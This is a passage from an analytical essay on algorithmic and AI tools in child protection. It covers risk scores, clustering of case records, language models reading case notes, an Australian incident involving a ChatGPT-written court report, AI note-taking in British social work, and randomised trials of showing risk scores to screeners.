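The county has a better argument: screeners use the same records, so removing the tool wouldn't remove the problems with the data. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga and colleagues, notes that Allegheny's call workers can see hundreds of data elements about the people in a report, including criminal history and earlier contact with the agency, but struggle to use them systematically. If the county stopped using the tool, screeners would still see the father's jail record. One might ignore it, and another might give it far more weight than the model does.

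A score at least applies the same weights to every family, and the audit supports Dare and Gambrill's point that outsiders can check a score's errors more easily than a screener's. The ACLU could remove the juvenile probation data from the model and measure the effect, but nobody can rerun a screener's past decisions with one fact removed.

Questionnaires have the same problem, as the Washington study shows. In California, researchers built a model from child-protection records alone and compared the riskiest 7 percent of children by its scores with the riskiest 7 percent by the state's structured assessment questionnaire. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that 74.9 percent of the model's group entered foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of the questionnaire's group. The model's group also had more substantiated allegations and more repeat reports. The model's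 advantage is large, but all three outcomes are proxies from the agency's own files, and a model built from those files may be particularly good at predicting what the agency will record next.

The argument about shared records is persuasive against the assumption that unaided judgement is free of these biases. It is weaker when a worker can find out what the file omits. A screener can ask the caller whether Ben's mother is ill, or notice that a parent's only jail term was 15 years ago, which an "ever in" flag doesn't show. The comparison with unaided screeners justifies having some score, but it doesn't justify every variable in this one. The ACLU's refitted models would apply equally consistent weights without the contested records, and they ranked children almost as accurately.

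## Studies that sort children and families into groups

Clustering puts similar cases together, and researchers then name each group based on what its cases have in common. It doesn't predict an outcome, so it needs no proxy for harm. But no later event can show the grouping to be wrong, even though several of the researchers' own decisions affect which group a child ends up in.

### How clustering works

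A researcher first chooses the features to compare, such as a child's age and number of earlier reports. She puts them on comparable scales, chooses a measure of how similar two cases are, and decides how many groups to form. Software then assigns each case to a group.

A common method, k-means, measures similarity as distance. The software places *k* starting points, or centres, among the cases and assigns each case to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its cases, reassigns the cases, and repeats both steps until no case changes group. The aim is to minimise the total squared distance between cases and their centres:

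$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{i \in C_j} \lVert x_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

Here *x* stands for a case's features, *C* for a group and *μ* for its centre. The result can depend on the starting points, so researchers usually run the method several times and keep the grouping with the smallest total.

Take seven invented children and ask for two groups. Three of them are aged 1, 2 and 3 and have 0, 2 and 1 earlier reports. Another three are aged 9, 10 and 11 and have 7, 9 and 8. The seventh, Mia, is seven years old and has one earlier report. The younger children's centre is at age 2 with one report, and the older children's is at age 10 with eight. Mia's squared distance from the younger centre is 5² + 0² = 25, and from the older one it is 3² + 7² = 58, so she joins the younger group. Small changes to the data can move her:

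| Version of the data | Distance² to younger centre | Distance² to older centre | Mia's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age in years | 25 | 58 | Younger |
| Age in months | 3,600 | 1,345 | Older |
| Mia's report count missing, filled with 0 | 26 | 73 | Younger |
| Mia's report count missing, filled with the others' average, 4.5 | 37.25 | 21.25 | Older |

Mia's data are the same in the first two rows, but measuring age in months instead of years makes the age differences twelve times as large, so they outweigh the differences in reports. Researchers often deal with this by dividing each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of its spread. Doing so puts Mia back in the younger group here, but the researchers are still deciding that a typical difference in age matters as much as a typical difference in reports.

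If the researcher asks for three groups, Mia is alone in one of them. The total squared distance falls from 26.75 to 8, and it would be zero with seven groups, so a smaller total isn't enough to justify more groups.

K-means also produces groups when the data contain none. If it is run on one child of every age from 0 to 17 and set to make two groups, it separates the children under 9 from the rest, although the gap between 8 and 9 is no larger than any other gap. If it is set to make three, it puts the 8-year-old in a middle group aged 6 to 11.

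Researchers sometimes choose the number of groups in advance. *A Parametric Model for Generating Synthetic Homelessness and Housing Administrative Data* (2026) used k-means to sort log entries from homeless shelters into four groups. The researchers had already put every entry with an overdose-related word into a separate fifth group because they thought those events were too important to leave to the algorithm. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means the researchers partly designed the five groups themselves.

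### Latent class analysis

Child-protection records often consist of boxes that a worker has ticked or left blank, and latent class analysis suits such data better than distances do. It assumes that every family belongs to one of several hidden classes, and that each box has a particular chance of being ticked in each class. The software estimates the size of the classes and these chances together, adjusting them until they make the observed records as likely as possible. The probability that a family with ticks *x* belongs to class *c* is then

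$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\pi_c \prod_j \theta_{jc}^{x_j}(1-\theta_{jc})^{1-x_j}}{\sum_k \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{jk}^{x_j}(1-\theta_{jk})^{1-x_j}}$$

where *π* is the share of families in a class, *θ* is the chance of a tick for box *j* in that class, and *x* is 1 for a tick and 0 for a blank. The formula treats the boxes as unrelated to each other within a class. Unlike k-means, it gives each family a probability for every class, which shows how doubtful the assignment is. That information disappears if someone records only the most likely class.

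### Twelve categories of need in England

The largest study of this kind is *Categorising Demand for Child Welfare Services Using Latent Class Analysis* (Hood, Goldacre and colleagues, 2023). English social workers finish an assessment by ticking the relevant items on a national checklist, such as a parent's drug misuse or a child's self-harm. The researchers used 3.6 million assessments from 2014 to 2021 that had at least one tick. These contained 134,058 different combinations of ticked items.

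The researchers fitted models with between one and 40 classes and compared them on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra classes. The criterion levelled off after ten classes, so it didn't settle the number. They chose eleven because that model separated the classes better and they could interpret each one. Assessments where the worker had ticked only "other" became a twelfth category, which made up 13 percent of the total and gave no information about what the child needed.

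Five of the categories show how loosely a name can fit:

| Category | Share of assessments | Most common item | Neglect ticked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic abuse and violence | 19.7% | Violence towards a parent, 75% | 4% |
| Complexities around parental mental health | 18.4% | Parent's mental health, 57% | 23% |
| Complex domestic abuse/risks at home | 7.2% | Emotional abuse, 81% | 53% |
| Neglect | 4.4% | Neglect, 100% | 100% |
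| Risks in and outside the home | 2.4% | Child's drug misuse, 64% | 39% |

In 43 percent of the assessments in the parental mental health category, the social worker had recorded no concern about a parent's mental health. The neglect category contains only about a quarter of the assessments in which a worker ticked neglect, an estimate that comes from multiplying each category's size by its rate of neglect. The rest are in other categories, so a manager who counted only the neglect category would miss them.

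The formula also shows how uncertain one family's category can be. Suppose a social worker ticks two boxes, one for domestic violence towards a parent and one for that parent's mental health. Using the published percentages, the family has roughly a 55 percent chance of belonging to the parental mental health category and a 40 percent chance of belonging to the domestic abuse category. If the worker also ticks the box for violence towards the child, the chance of belonging to the domestic abuse category rises to about 90 percent. Two workers could easily disagree about that box if the child heard the violence but nobody hit her. Hood and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked whether social workers would record similar cases the same way.

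The researchers measured how clearly the model separated the classes on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every case belongs to one class with certainty. The eleven-class model scored 0.74. By the usual formula, a family split evenly between two of the eleven classes would score about 0.71 on its own, so the average must include many assessments that, like this family's, don't clearly belong to any one class.

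The categories were consistent across places and years. After adjusting for model complexity, a model with the same categories everywhere fitted better than one that let them vary between 147 local authorities, and the same was true across years. The categories also reappeared when the researchers analysed children's first assessments separately from later ones. This is good evidence that the same combinations of ticks recur across England, but weaker evidence about the families, because all the authorities use the same checklist. Some authorities also by convention tick only one item, which could help to create a category in which neglect appears almost alone.

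Even a stable set of categories can change when the sample changes. Hood, Goldacre and colleagues (2021) analysed 15,000 cases from six authorities in an earlier study, *Beyond the Toxic Trio*. They settled on seven classes but said six would also have been justifiable. One class, named "beyond parental control/highly vulnerable", included sexual abuse along with drug misuse and socially unacceptable behaviour. In the national study, sexual abuse became a separate category. A child whose only recorded problem was sexual abuse could therefore have moved from a label that suggests bad behaviour to one that names the abuse, with no change in her file.

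### Groups from other kinds of record

The English checklist has no item for poverty, so no poverty group could appear. In *Child Maltreatment Re-report, Substantiation, and Foster Care Placement*, Liu, Snyder-Fickler and colleagues (2025) coded the risk factors described in the text of 4,344 American intake reports. They found four groups, which they named "Financial Hardship", "Caregiver Drug Use", "Child Health Issues" and "Domestic Violence". Over the next three years, the financial hardship group had the highest risk of a new report and of foster care.

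That finding is useful for deciding where to spend money on rent or childcare. It doesn't show that these parents were more dangerous than the others, because new reports and placements are only proxies for harm. The risk patterns also differed between screened-in and screened-out reports, so groups based only on investigated families may not fit all the families a screener hears about.

Families with the same official finding can need different kinds of help. In *Family Profiles in Child Neglect Cases Substantiated by Child Protection Services*, Clément, Bérubé and colleagues studied 1,123 children in Quebec in cases where investigators had substantiated neglect. They found five family profiles, including "difficult children", "fragilized parents" and "isolated families". A parenting course might suit families in the "difficult children" group but do little for an isolated mother who has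 nobody to look after her baby while she works.

The meaning of "chronic" in a group's name also depends on a coding rule. *Intergenerational continuity of multidimensional patterns of child maltreatment exposure* measures chronicity by the number of developmental periods in which maltreatment occurred, with "two or more" as the highest value. Under that rule, a child neglected for a few months as a toddler and again at twelve gets the same value as one neglected throughout childhood.

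Caregivers' needs can also change after they have been labeled. *Profiling changes in the needs of caregivers* followed 589 American caregivers of children aged one to three for 18 months. A quarter had several kinds of need throughout, while 24 percent belonged to a class whose needs changed. A label based on the first interview could soon have been wrong for caregivers in that class.

### Finding topics in case notes

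Researchers can also use a topic model to sort the text in families' files. The model groups words that tend to appear in the same documents into "topics". One document can contain several topics, so the method doesn't put each family in a single group.

*Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2023) applied such a model to 12,391 notes about 462 families. Workers at an agency in the American Midwest had written the notes while helping parents get their children back. The researchers read the notes about 30 families, then gave the model "anchor words" to steer it towards four kinds of topic. For risk factors they used "neglect", "violent", "anger", "drug", "criminal" and "behavior". The other three sets covered protective factors, practical matters such as rent, and procedures such as court hearings.

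The researchers tried between 4 and 20 topics and six strengths for the anchor words, and kept the version whose topics best accounted for the connections between words. That version had 19 topics and the strongest anchoring. But scores on this measure tended to rise as they added topics, and they had decided to stay below 20 so that people could interpret the results. The number 19 therefore reflects that limit more than any natural division in the notes.

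Four of the researchers labelled the topics separately and then agreed on the names. The most prominent topic, "Substance Misuse and Mental Health Issues", has the keywords "behavior", "drug", "anger", "neglect" and "violent". The researchers had supplied all five as anchor words, so the grouping did not come from the model. Topics without anchor words are more informative. One has the keywords "kisses", "burped" and "engaged", and comes from workers' descriptions of parents' supervised visits. Others cover missed calls, scheduling and strained relations with caseworkers, which a checklist of family problems would leave out.

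The researchers also divided the notes of families with more than 40 contacts into ten equal parts to see which topics became more or less common as a case went on. They concluded that no estimate of risk at a single moment gives a complete picture of a family. This seems reasonable as a conclusion about how cases develop, but a topic shows only what workers wrote about. For example, a note that a father has stopped using drugs and a note that he has started both contain the word "drug".

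### Planning services and judging one child

Groups are most useful to the people who plan services. A director can plan for twelve combinations of need more easily than for 134,058, and doesn't need to know exactly which family belongs in which group. Hood and colleagues' English categories include several patterns of domestic abuse, some without substance misuse or parental mental illness, so the "toxic trio" of these problems that professionals often speak of is a simplification. *Predictors of re-referral to children's social care services* (2024) found that re-referral rates varied considerably between categories, which could help an authority decide where its support ends too soon.

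Using the groups to choose help for individual families is more ambitious. In *Child protection cases, one size fits all*, Rijbroek, Strating and colleagues clustered 250 Dutch families under court-ordered supervision so that agencies could tailor their case management. To justify this tailoring, an agency would need evidence that families do better when workers choose services by group than when they ask each family what it needs, and clustering can't provide that evidence.

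If a boy's file says he belongs to a "chronic neglect group", it means that his recorded features fit that group better than the other groups the researchers allowed. A caseworker might misread the label as a finding that someone has neglected him for years. The software assigned it using entries already in his file, so it adds no new fact about him. It does add a comparison with other families, which could prompt a useful question. If half the families in a group have problems with alcohol, it makes sense to ask this family about alcohol, but not to arrange treatment before hearing the answer.

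None of these studies documents an agency using the study's groups to decide what happens to an individual child. Hood and colleagues published code that assigns new assessments to their categories, but they offered it to authorities for studying their own caseloads.

A tool in Mie Prefecture, Japan, grew out of research by the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). AIST's *Development of Child Abuse Response and Decision Making Support System Employing AI* (2021) explains that the tool estimates the severity of abuse and the likelihood of recurrence as soon as a worker enters a new case. According to a Japanese science news report, 客観日本's *AI を活用した児童虐待対応支援システムを開発* (2019), the danger estimate uses probabilistic latent semantic analysis. This method is related to latent class analysis and treats each case as a mixture of hidden groups. Takaoka, Sakamoto and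 colleagues (2018) had used it in *AI implication for child abuse and neglect* to find four clusters in one prefecture's abuse records.

All of Mie's child guidance centres have used the tool since July 2020. Workers see an overall risk, a probability of recurrence and similar past cases, according to the prefecture's presentation, 三重県児童相談センター's *三重県におけるAIを活用した児童虐待支援システムの導入について*, which doesn't mention group labels. A grouping method helps to produce a number about an individual child, but there is no record of workers in Mie deciding cases by cluster.

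The presentation also describes a problem with the overall risk figure, which tends to be high when a worker has marked many items "unknown". Experienced staff sometimes disagree with it. The figure may be high because the model matches a sparse new file to past files that were sparse due to urgency. A child psychologist at one of the centres made sensible use of this pattern by investigating the unknown items first.

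## Tests of models that read case notes

A score built from database fields does not distinguish between two families the agency has put in the same category, even when the callers described very different things. Those details are recorded only in text, first in the screener's account of the call and later in workers' notes on visits and conversations. Some researchers convert this text into numbers and use them to predict an outcome, as a risk model does. Others use a language model to find facts in the notes or summarize them, and leave the judgement to the worker.

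### Predicting which children go home

*Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) tested whether case notes predict outcomes better than standard assessments do. The researchers worked with an agency in the American Midwest whose family preservation team helps parents get their children back. When the team finishes with a family, its caseworkers recommend an outcome to the court, citing both the notes and the assessment scores as evidence.

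Parents rate their own attitudes to parenting on the Adult Adolescent Parenting Inventory, and caseworkers rate such things as the family's home, safety and relationships on the North Carolina Family Assessment Scale. The agency aims to collect both assessments at the start and end of its work with a family. Many scores were missing because parents had refused, were in hospital or jail, or had moved to another state.

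The researchers had notes and a recorded outcome for 277 families. They joined each family's notes into one document and used a topic model to reduce it to 19 numbers, one for each topic's share of the text. They sorted the outcomes into "reunified" and "not reunified". The "not reunified" group included adoption, guardianship, and cases where the agency was still planning for both a return home and an alternative. More than 80 percent of cases ended in reunification.

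The researchers trained models on 70 percent of the families and tested them on the rest. Because so few training families had not reunified, they blended similar real cases into artificial ones until they had 500 cases with each outcome. This is meant to keep a model from predicting only the more common outcome, but it adds no new families to the training data, and several of the models still predicted reunification for every family in the test. The counts below, for the random forest models, are calculated from the published rates.

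| Information used | Families tested | Not reunified, and predicted correctly | Reunified, but predicted not to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents' assessment | 44 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 38 |
| Caseworkers' assessment | 67 | 1 of 11 | 3 of 56 |
| Both assessments | 40 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 33 |
| Notes only | 84 | 5 of 14 | 16 of 70 |
| Parents' assessment and notes | 44 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 38 |
| Both assessments and notes | 40 | 0 of 7 | 1 of 33 |

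The model that used the parents' assessment was right for 86 percent of families, the same as if it had predicted reunification for all of them. The assessments barely helped the models predict which families would not reunify.

The notes-only model found more of those families, but mainly because it predicted the outcome more often. It flagged 21 families and was right about five, or 24 percent, compared with a base rate of 17 percent. A model that flagged 21 of the 84 families at random would find five or more about a quarter of the time. The test therefore gives little reason to think the notes, in this form, predicted the outcome.

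Moon and colleagues take a slightly more favourable view of the notes. They point out that the model identified 36 percent of the cases that did not end in reunification, compared with 20 percent for random guessing that predicts that outcome for one family in five. They also say the model did worse than random guessing that predicts it for half the families. Neither comparison accounts for false alarms. Guessing at the second rate would identify half of the families who did not reunify, but it would also be wrong about half of those who did.

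The failure of the assessments is surprising because some of the scores came from the end of the team's work, shortly before the decision they were supposed to inform. Moon and colleagues suggest that both sets of raters had reasons to be generous. Most parents want their children back, and the team exists to help them achieve that. The designers of the two assessments also meant them to help workers choose services and goals, and an assessment can be useful for that without predicting a court's decision.

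The result for the notes is less conclusive. Only 14 test families had not reunified, and Moon and colleagues acknowledge that turning the notes into the 19 numbers hid much of the detail. The outcome was also only a proxy for whether a child was safe at home. Their study is good evidence against predicting outcomes from topic shares, but the notes may still contain facts that a caseworker needs.

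### What the writer leaves out

A model that kept all the detail would still depend on what the worker chose to write. Moon and colleagues found that some caseworkers who drove a child to see a parent recorded the child's emotions, while others recorded only the travel arrangements. A model would detect distress in one child's file and none in another's, even if both children had cried on the drive.

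Caseworkers leave some details out of their notes deliberately. When a case involved a criminal investigation, they wrote that they had done so to comply with privacy law. Those cases may well include some of the most dangerous ones, so a missing detail can mean very different things.

Two writers can also contradict each other. Moon and colleagues cite an example from the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts in which one police officer wrote that a home was in fair condition and had food, while another wrote that the same home was dirty and had none. A language model could find both statements, but it could not determine from the text which officer was right. A single writer can be inconsistent too, as when Washington investigators' forms conflicted with their own notes.

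Notes also present the agency's side of a dispute. Moon and colleagues argue that workers may play down the surveillance and coercion that parents experience. A parent described in the notes as having "declined to engage" might say that she had asked for a lawyer. But they also cite Field and colleagues (2023), whose work suggests that adding text to administrative data may reduce racial disparities in predictions of placement. Notes are not always more biased than the administrative data they supplement, and an agency would have to test its own records to see whether they are.

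### Finding facts in a long file

Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, process words in context, so unlike topic models, they can usually distinguish "he has stopped drinking" from "he has started drinking". This makes them better suited to extraction, which means checking whether a note mentions a particular fact, such as a weapon in the home.

Researchers check extraction against people who have coded the same text by hand. Simple agreement can mislead. If 10 notes in 100 mention violence, a model that answers "no" every time agrees with the human coder on 90 of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

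$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of notes on which the model and the coder agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each answers "yes". The model that always answers "no" has a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. Language models can come close to 1 for concrete subjects such as opioids and firearms, but tend to do less well on domestic violence, which a writer may describe without naming. Even a kappa of 1 would mean only that the model and the coder labelled the notes in the same way, and both would miss violence that the worker never wrote about.

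Judging whether a family is making progress is harder. At the Midwestern agency, a service plan lists what family members must do before the case can close, and the case notes should record their progress. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) combined language models with automatic grouping of notes by theme to track this progress. One obstacle was that the goals went out of date when a new emergency arose and caseworkers dealt with that instead of the written plan. Suppose a mother's plan requires a parenting course, but she then loses her flat and the notes are about housing for two months. A model that looks for progress towards the plan's goals will find very little, although she and her caseworker may have been working hard on the more urgent problem.

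The study also found that frontline workers and managers had different views of a caseworker's duties, so there was no fully agreed standard of progress for a model to meet. Shion Guha, one of Moon's co-authors on the 2024 study, compares language models' results with labels that people assigned by hand in slides published by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care. He reports that the models had more trouble identifying the relevant notes as cases became more complex and uncertain. This is a problem for agencies because workers most need help with long, confusing files.

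*The Accuracy Trap* (2026) applied the same method to the agency's data. The researchers gave a language model a case note and a goal from the service plan to determine whether the note documented progress. They ran the model locally, which can keep confidential notes away from an outside company. They set its "temperature", which controls the randomness of its wording, to 0.1. Repeated runs at that setting will mostly give the same answer, but that answer can still be wrong.

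The US government has planned to use extraction to rank urgent cases at the Office of Refugee Resettlement, which cares for unaccompanied migrant children. HHS's *Triaging Notice of Concern Submissions* describes a system that would turn notices of concern into structured fields and recommend which ones staff should review first. Staff would still make the decisions, but a low ranking could delay help for a child, and the structured fields could lose the details that make a written notice useful.

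### A court report in Victoria

In 2023 a child-protection worker in Victoria, Australia, used ChatGPT to help write a report for the Children's Court. Such reports describe the risks to a child and the parents' ability to keep the child safe, to help the court decide whether the child needs protection. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, investigated. Its *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) is the most detailed public account of generated text distorting a child-protection record.

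The child's parents had been charged with sexual offences, though not against this child. The court report stated that the father had used a child's doll for sexual purposes. Later, it presented the same doll as a family strength, because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys". It also called the sexual behaviour "alleged misconduct" and credited the parents with care and support. The department told OVIC that this wording made the risk of sexual and psychological harm look less severe.

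The doll existed, and a doll is a suitable toy for a young child, but the text separated the doll from what the father had done with it and so presented evidence of danger as evidence of good parenting. Unlike in the usual example of an AI "hallucination", the model did not invent a fact, so a reviewer who checked only whether the doll existed would have approved the sentence.

OVIC attributes the mistake to ChatGPT's failure to understand context, which is plausible, but nobody could recover what the worker had typed. If the worker asked for a paragraph about the child's toys without mentioning the father's behaviour, the model lacked the information needed to identify the doll as evidence of danger. Either way, the worker had the full facts and did not correct the passage. The incident also involved a 2023 version of ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of how often current models make such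 mistakes.

The worker's team manager reviewed and signed off the report. About a week later, a departmental lawyer preparing for a hearing noticed its odd language and weak risk assessment, and the department replaced it. OVIC found that the errors had not changed any decision by the court or the department. The court had already removed the child from the parents under interim orders.

The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year, and found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100. The signs included sophisticated language, American spelling and overly positive descriptions. The count does not measure errors, and it is a poor measure of use because reviewers found it hard to tell generated text from the unit's generally weak practice, and sometimes disagreed with each other. They judged that none of the other documents had distorted risk as badly as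 the court report.

One passage from that review describes a family home with empty pizza boxes, mildew on the bathroom walls and a musty smell. The worker may have seen all of it, but a language model can also turn "house very untidy" into a similar description. A judge who read it would reasonably assume that someone had witnessed the details, whereas a vague note at least makes it obvious how little the worker recorded.

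OVIC also found that the worker had probably entered names and other personal details into ChatGPT, disclosing them to OpenAI. It ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child-protection staff until 5 November 2026.

### Note-taking in British social work

Many British councils have openly adopted AI note-taking. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) describes "digital scribes" that record an assessment meeting, transcribe it and summarise it in a standard template. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, which found such tools in use for social care at 85 local authorities. In November 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care announced guidance encouraging more social care services to use AI (*New AI guidance to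 cut paperwork and free more time for care*, 2026).

The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers from 17 authorities in England and Scotland about AI transcription tools during 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a social-care advice organisation. The interviews covered adults' and children's services. *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*, in Local Government Lawyer, reports that staff were enthusiastic and many said the tools saved time. The institute's Imogen Parker argues that social workers could spend much more time with the people in their care. In *Scribe and prejudice*, Parker (2026) also warns of serious consequences if nobody reviews the output properly.

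CARE mentions official records that wrongly warned of suicidal thoughts. If a false warning like this appeared in a mother's file, a later worker might treat her as a danger to herself and perhaps to her child. Interviews with 39 people can show that such errors happen but not how often, especially since workers can't report errors they didn't notice.

Note-taking tools could also reduce some older problems with case notes. A worker who writes up a visit that evening relies on memory and chooses what to include, whereas a transcript keeps the family's own words. This benefit depends on the agency keeping the transcript. If it saves only the summary, the model's selection replaces the worker's, and nobody can check it against what the family said.

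Errors in a generated case note also spread further than errors in a summary of an existing file, because the note becomes the official record. The next worker may copy an error into an assessment, and a model that extracts risk factors will pick it up. That model could match human coders perfectly and still extract a false suicide risk that an earlier model had added to the note.

Agencies rely on workers to catch such mistakes. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute's finding that social workers take full responsibility for the tools, but disagree widely about how reliable the tools are and what a "human in the loop" means. In survey results presented by the Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School, people were fairly happy with digital scribes as long as a human checked the output, but strongly disliked having no human involved. In Victoria,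 however, the error reached the court even though both the worker and the manager had the chance to check the report.

### Summaries of barring referrals

Britain's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) now uses AI summaries when deciding whom to place on lists that legally bar people from working with children or vulnerable adults. Its experience applies only indirectly to child protection, because DBS caseworkers do not decide whether a child is safe at home. But like child-protection caseworkers, they have to find a few important facts in a mixed bundle of evidence.

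*An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes at length from the transparency record that the government published for the tool in October 2026. When a caseworker first opens a referral submitted through the online portal, the system attaches a summary that cites the source document for each point. According to the record, caseworkers still review the evidence and make every decision. About 16 caseworkers handle roughly 1,200 cases a month, or three or four each per working day.

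The tool searches the evidence for relevant passages, and a language model writes a summary from them. Automated checks then test whether the summary follows from those passages. The checks should catch many invented facts, but Illingworth points out that they can't detect when the search has missed a page. Suppose page 52 of a referral contains a former colleague's account of an earlier complaint. If the search doesn't find that page, every sentence in the summary can be correct, with a working citation, and the summary will still leave out the complaint.

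Illingworth argues that this kind of omission is the greater danger, and the service's procedure supports his view. When the service proposes to bar someone, that person receives the evidence and has eight weeks to respond, so they have a chance to correct a false allegation. If a caseworker closes a case because the summary looked harmless, nobody outside the service is likely to notice what the summary left out. But Illingworth goes too far in treating the tool as a decision that no human needs to read the pages, because the service requires caseworkers to review the source material. It is unclear how thoroughly they will do so when they have a summary to read first.

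The service tested the tool on fabricated data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, and finally on about 140 real cases. It has published no accuracy figure. Even if testers had found no serious errors in the 140 real cases, the true rate could still have been about 2 percent, by the usual statistical rule for events not yet observed. At 1,200 cases a month, about 25 summaries a month would contain a serious error.

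### From an accurate summary to a better decision

One of the few published failure rates for official AI summaries comes from outside child protection. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026), Illingworth reports that the British interior ministry checked 203 summaries and 45 of them, or 22 percent, failed. The ministry has not published its marking form, so outsiders can't tell how serious a mistake had to be for a summary to fail.

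An error rate also depends on what the testers count. If each statement in a summary has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, then about 40 percent of summaries with 50 statements will contain at least one error. The tool's supplier could still truthfully advertise 99 percent accuracy. Neither figure includes missing facts, which testers can find only by reading the whole file.

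The two figures also don't show how many decisions go wrong. Suppose 60 of 1,200 summaries omit something important, and caseworkers who read the originals notice 48 of those omissions. If the missing fact would have changed the decision in four of the other 12 cases, the summaries cause four wrong decisions. But a tired caseworker reading a 300-page file without a summary also overlooks things. If caseworkers would have made ten wrong decisions without the tool, it has helped on balance.

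The Victorian court report contained serious errors but changed no decision, whereas even an accurate summary can change one through the order in which it presents the facts. If a summary opens with a father's conviction from 15 years ago and mentions his recent care of the children only in the last line, a worker may judge him more harshly than she would have after reading the file in order.

An agency could measure this using closed cases. It could give all workers the full file, give a randomly chosen half of them the summary as well, and compare their decisions with those of experienced staff who had read every page without time pressure. No family would be affected, and the comparison would include the mistakes that workers make without the summary. Interviews with users and investigations of single incidents can't provide that comparison.

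## Randomised trials of giving workers a risk score

Three American counties have tested risk scores on live reports by randomly choosing which families' scores to show staff. In Douglas and Larimer counties, Colorado, teams of workers used the scores to screen reports. In Northampton County, Pennsylvania, supervisors used them to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny.

### What random access to a score measures

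If staff can see the scores of only a randomly chosen group of families, that group and the rest should be alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, such as how alarmed the caller sounded. If the children whose scores were visible then do better by more than chance would explain, showing staff the scores must be the reason. Tests on past cases can't establish that showing staff the scores improves children's outcomes.

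Write $Y_i(1)$ for the number of injuries that child *i* will suffer if staff can see her score, and $Y_i(0)$ for the number if they can't. The trial estimates the average difference across all the children:

$$E[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)]$$

Nobody can observe both numbers for the same child, so a trial can't identify the children whom the score helped.

The average measures the combined effect of the score and how workers use it. An accurate score has no effect if workers ignore it or already know what it summarises. A poor score might still help if seeing any number prompted a team to reread a family's history. Researchers would have to show some teams a meaningless number to tell these possibilities apart, and neither Colorado trial did.

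The accuracy of the scores has to be checked separately, and a trial is a good place to do it. The software can score families in the control group without showing staff the results, so the scores can't influence later decisions. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports that children in the Larimer control group with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. Like the accuracy figures from past cases, this result describes groups of children rather than individuals.

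The conditions of a trial can also affect how people respond to a score. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) models this problem for judges who receive risk scores. In child protection, a team that sees scores for half its families might learn from them and judge the other half differently, which would make the measured effect smaller than the real one.

### Douglas County

The Centre for Social Data Analytics (2020), which built Douglas County's tool, first scored old reports that staff had already screened. Staff had screened out many of the highest-scoring children and sent many of the lowest-scoring ones to investigation. As in Allegheny, this measures how often staff and the model disagreed, not which was right. According to the Centre's *Douglas County Decision Aid*, the county then introduced the tool in February 2019 as a year-long randomised trial.

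The county randomly chose which screening teams could see scores. Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues write that those teams saw the score on a dial, beside a chart of predicted rates of removal within two years.

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman evaluated the trial and estimated that the score cut the time spent on each report by about 5 percent, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. Grimon and Mills add that investigation rates changed somewhat, but that the trial had too little statistical power to detect effects on what later happened to the children. Power is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists, so failing to detect an effect in a low-power trial is weak evidence that there was none.

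The pandemic was partly to blame, presumably because it disrupted follow-up of families in a trial that began in early 2019. Randomisation caused another problem because the county assigned access by team and day, so a family's score could be hidden at one meeting and visible at the next. For example, if half the teams can see scores on any given day, a family that is reported three times and has its score hidden at the first meeting has a 75 percent chance that at least one of the next two teams can see it. After a year, many families in the "hidden" group would have had a team that used the score, which would blur any difference between the groups in children's later safety.

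The blurring doesn't affect outcomes that a team settles in its meeting, such as how long it talks or whether it sends an investigator, so the trial is more informative about decisions than about what happens to children. Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues call the score's impact "unexpectedly modest", and their transcripts of the county's meetings suggest that workers rarely changed their minds because of it.

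### Larimer County

Grimon and Mills avoided the blurring by randomising households. The software assigned each family to one of two groups the first time it was reported during the trial, and the family stayed in that group if it was reported again. Grimon and Mills don't name the county, but the Allegheny County Department of Human Services identifies it as Larimer. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022, and the final analysis covers 4,681 children in 2,832 reports.

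Three or four teams of about five workers met each weekday morning. After someone read out a new allegation, a team member, usually the supervisor, looked up the report in the tool. The screen showed every child's score, with the highest most prominent, for families in the score group, and no scores for families in the control group. The workers knew about the trial and did not have to use the tool. They recorded a score in their notes for 73 percent of the children whose scores were available.

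The model relied mainly on families' earlier contact with child protection, and workers could look up nearly all of that information themselves. It didn't use the new allegation. Its AUC was 0.76. The predicted chance of removal within two years was under 0.5 percent for a score of 1, 14 percent for a score of 15 and 48 percent for a score of 20.

Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records, which neither the county nor the model's developers had produced. They counted visits starting 30 days after the first report, because an investigation can itself lead to a medical examination. The table gives visits per 100 children, and one visit can fall into several categories. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the score had no effect.

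| Type of hospital visit | Control group | Estimated change with score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
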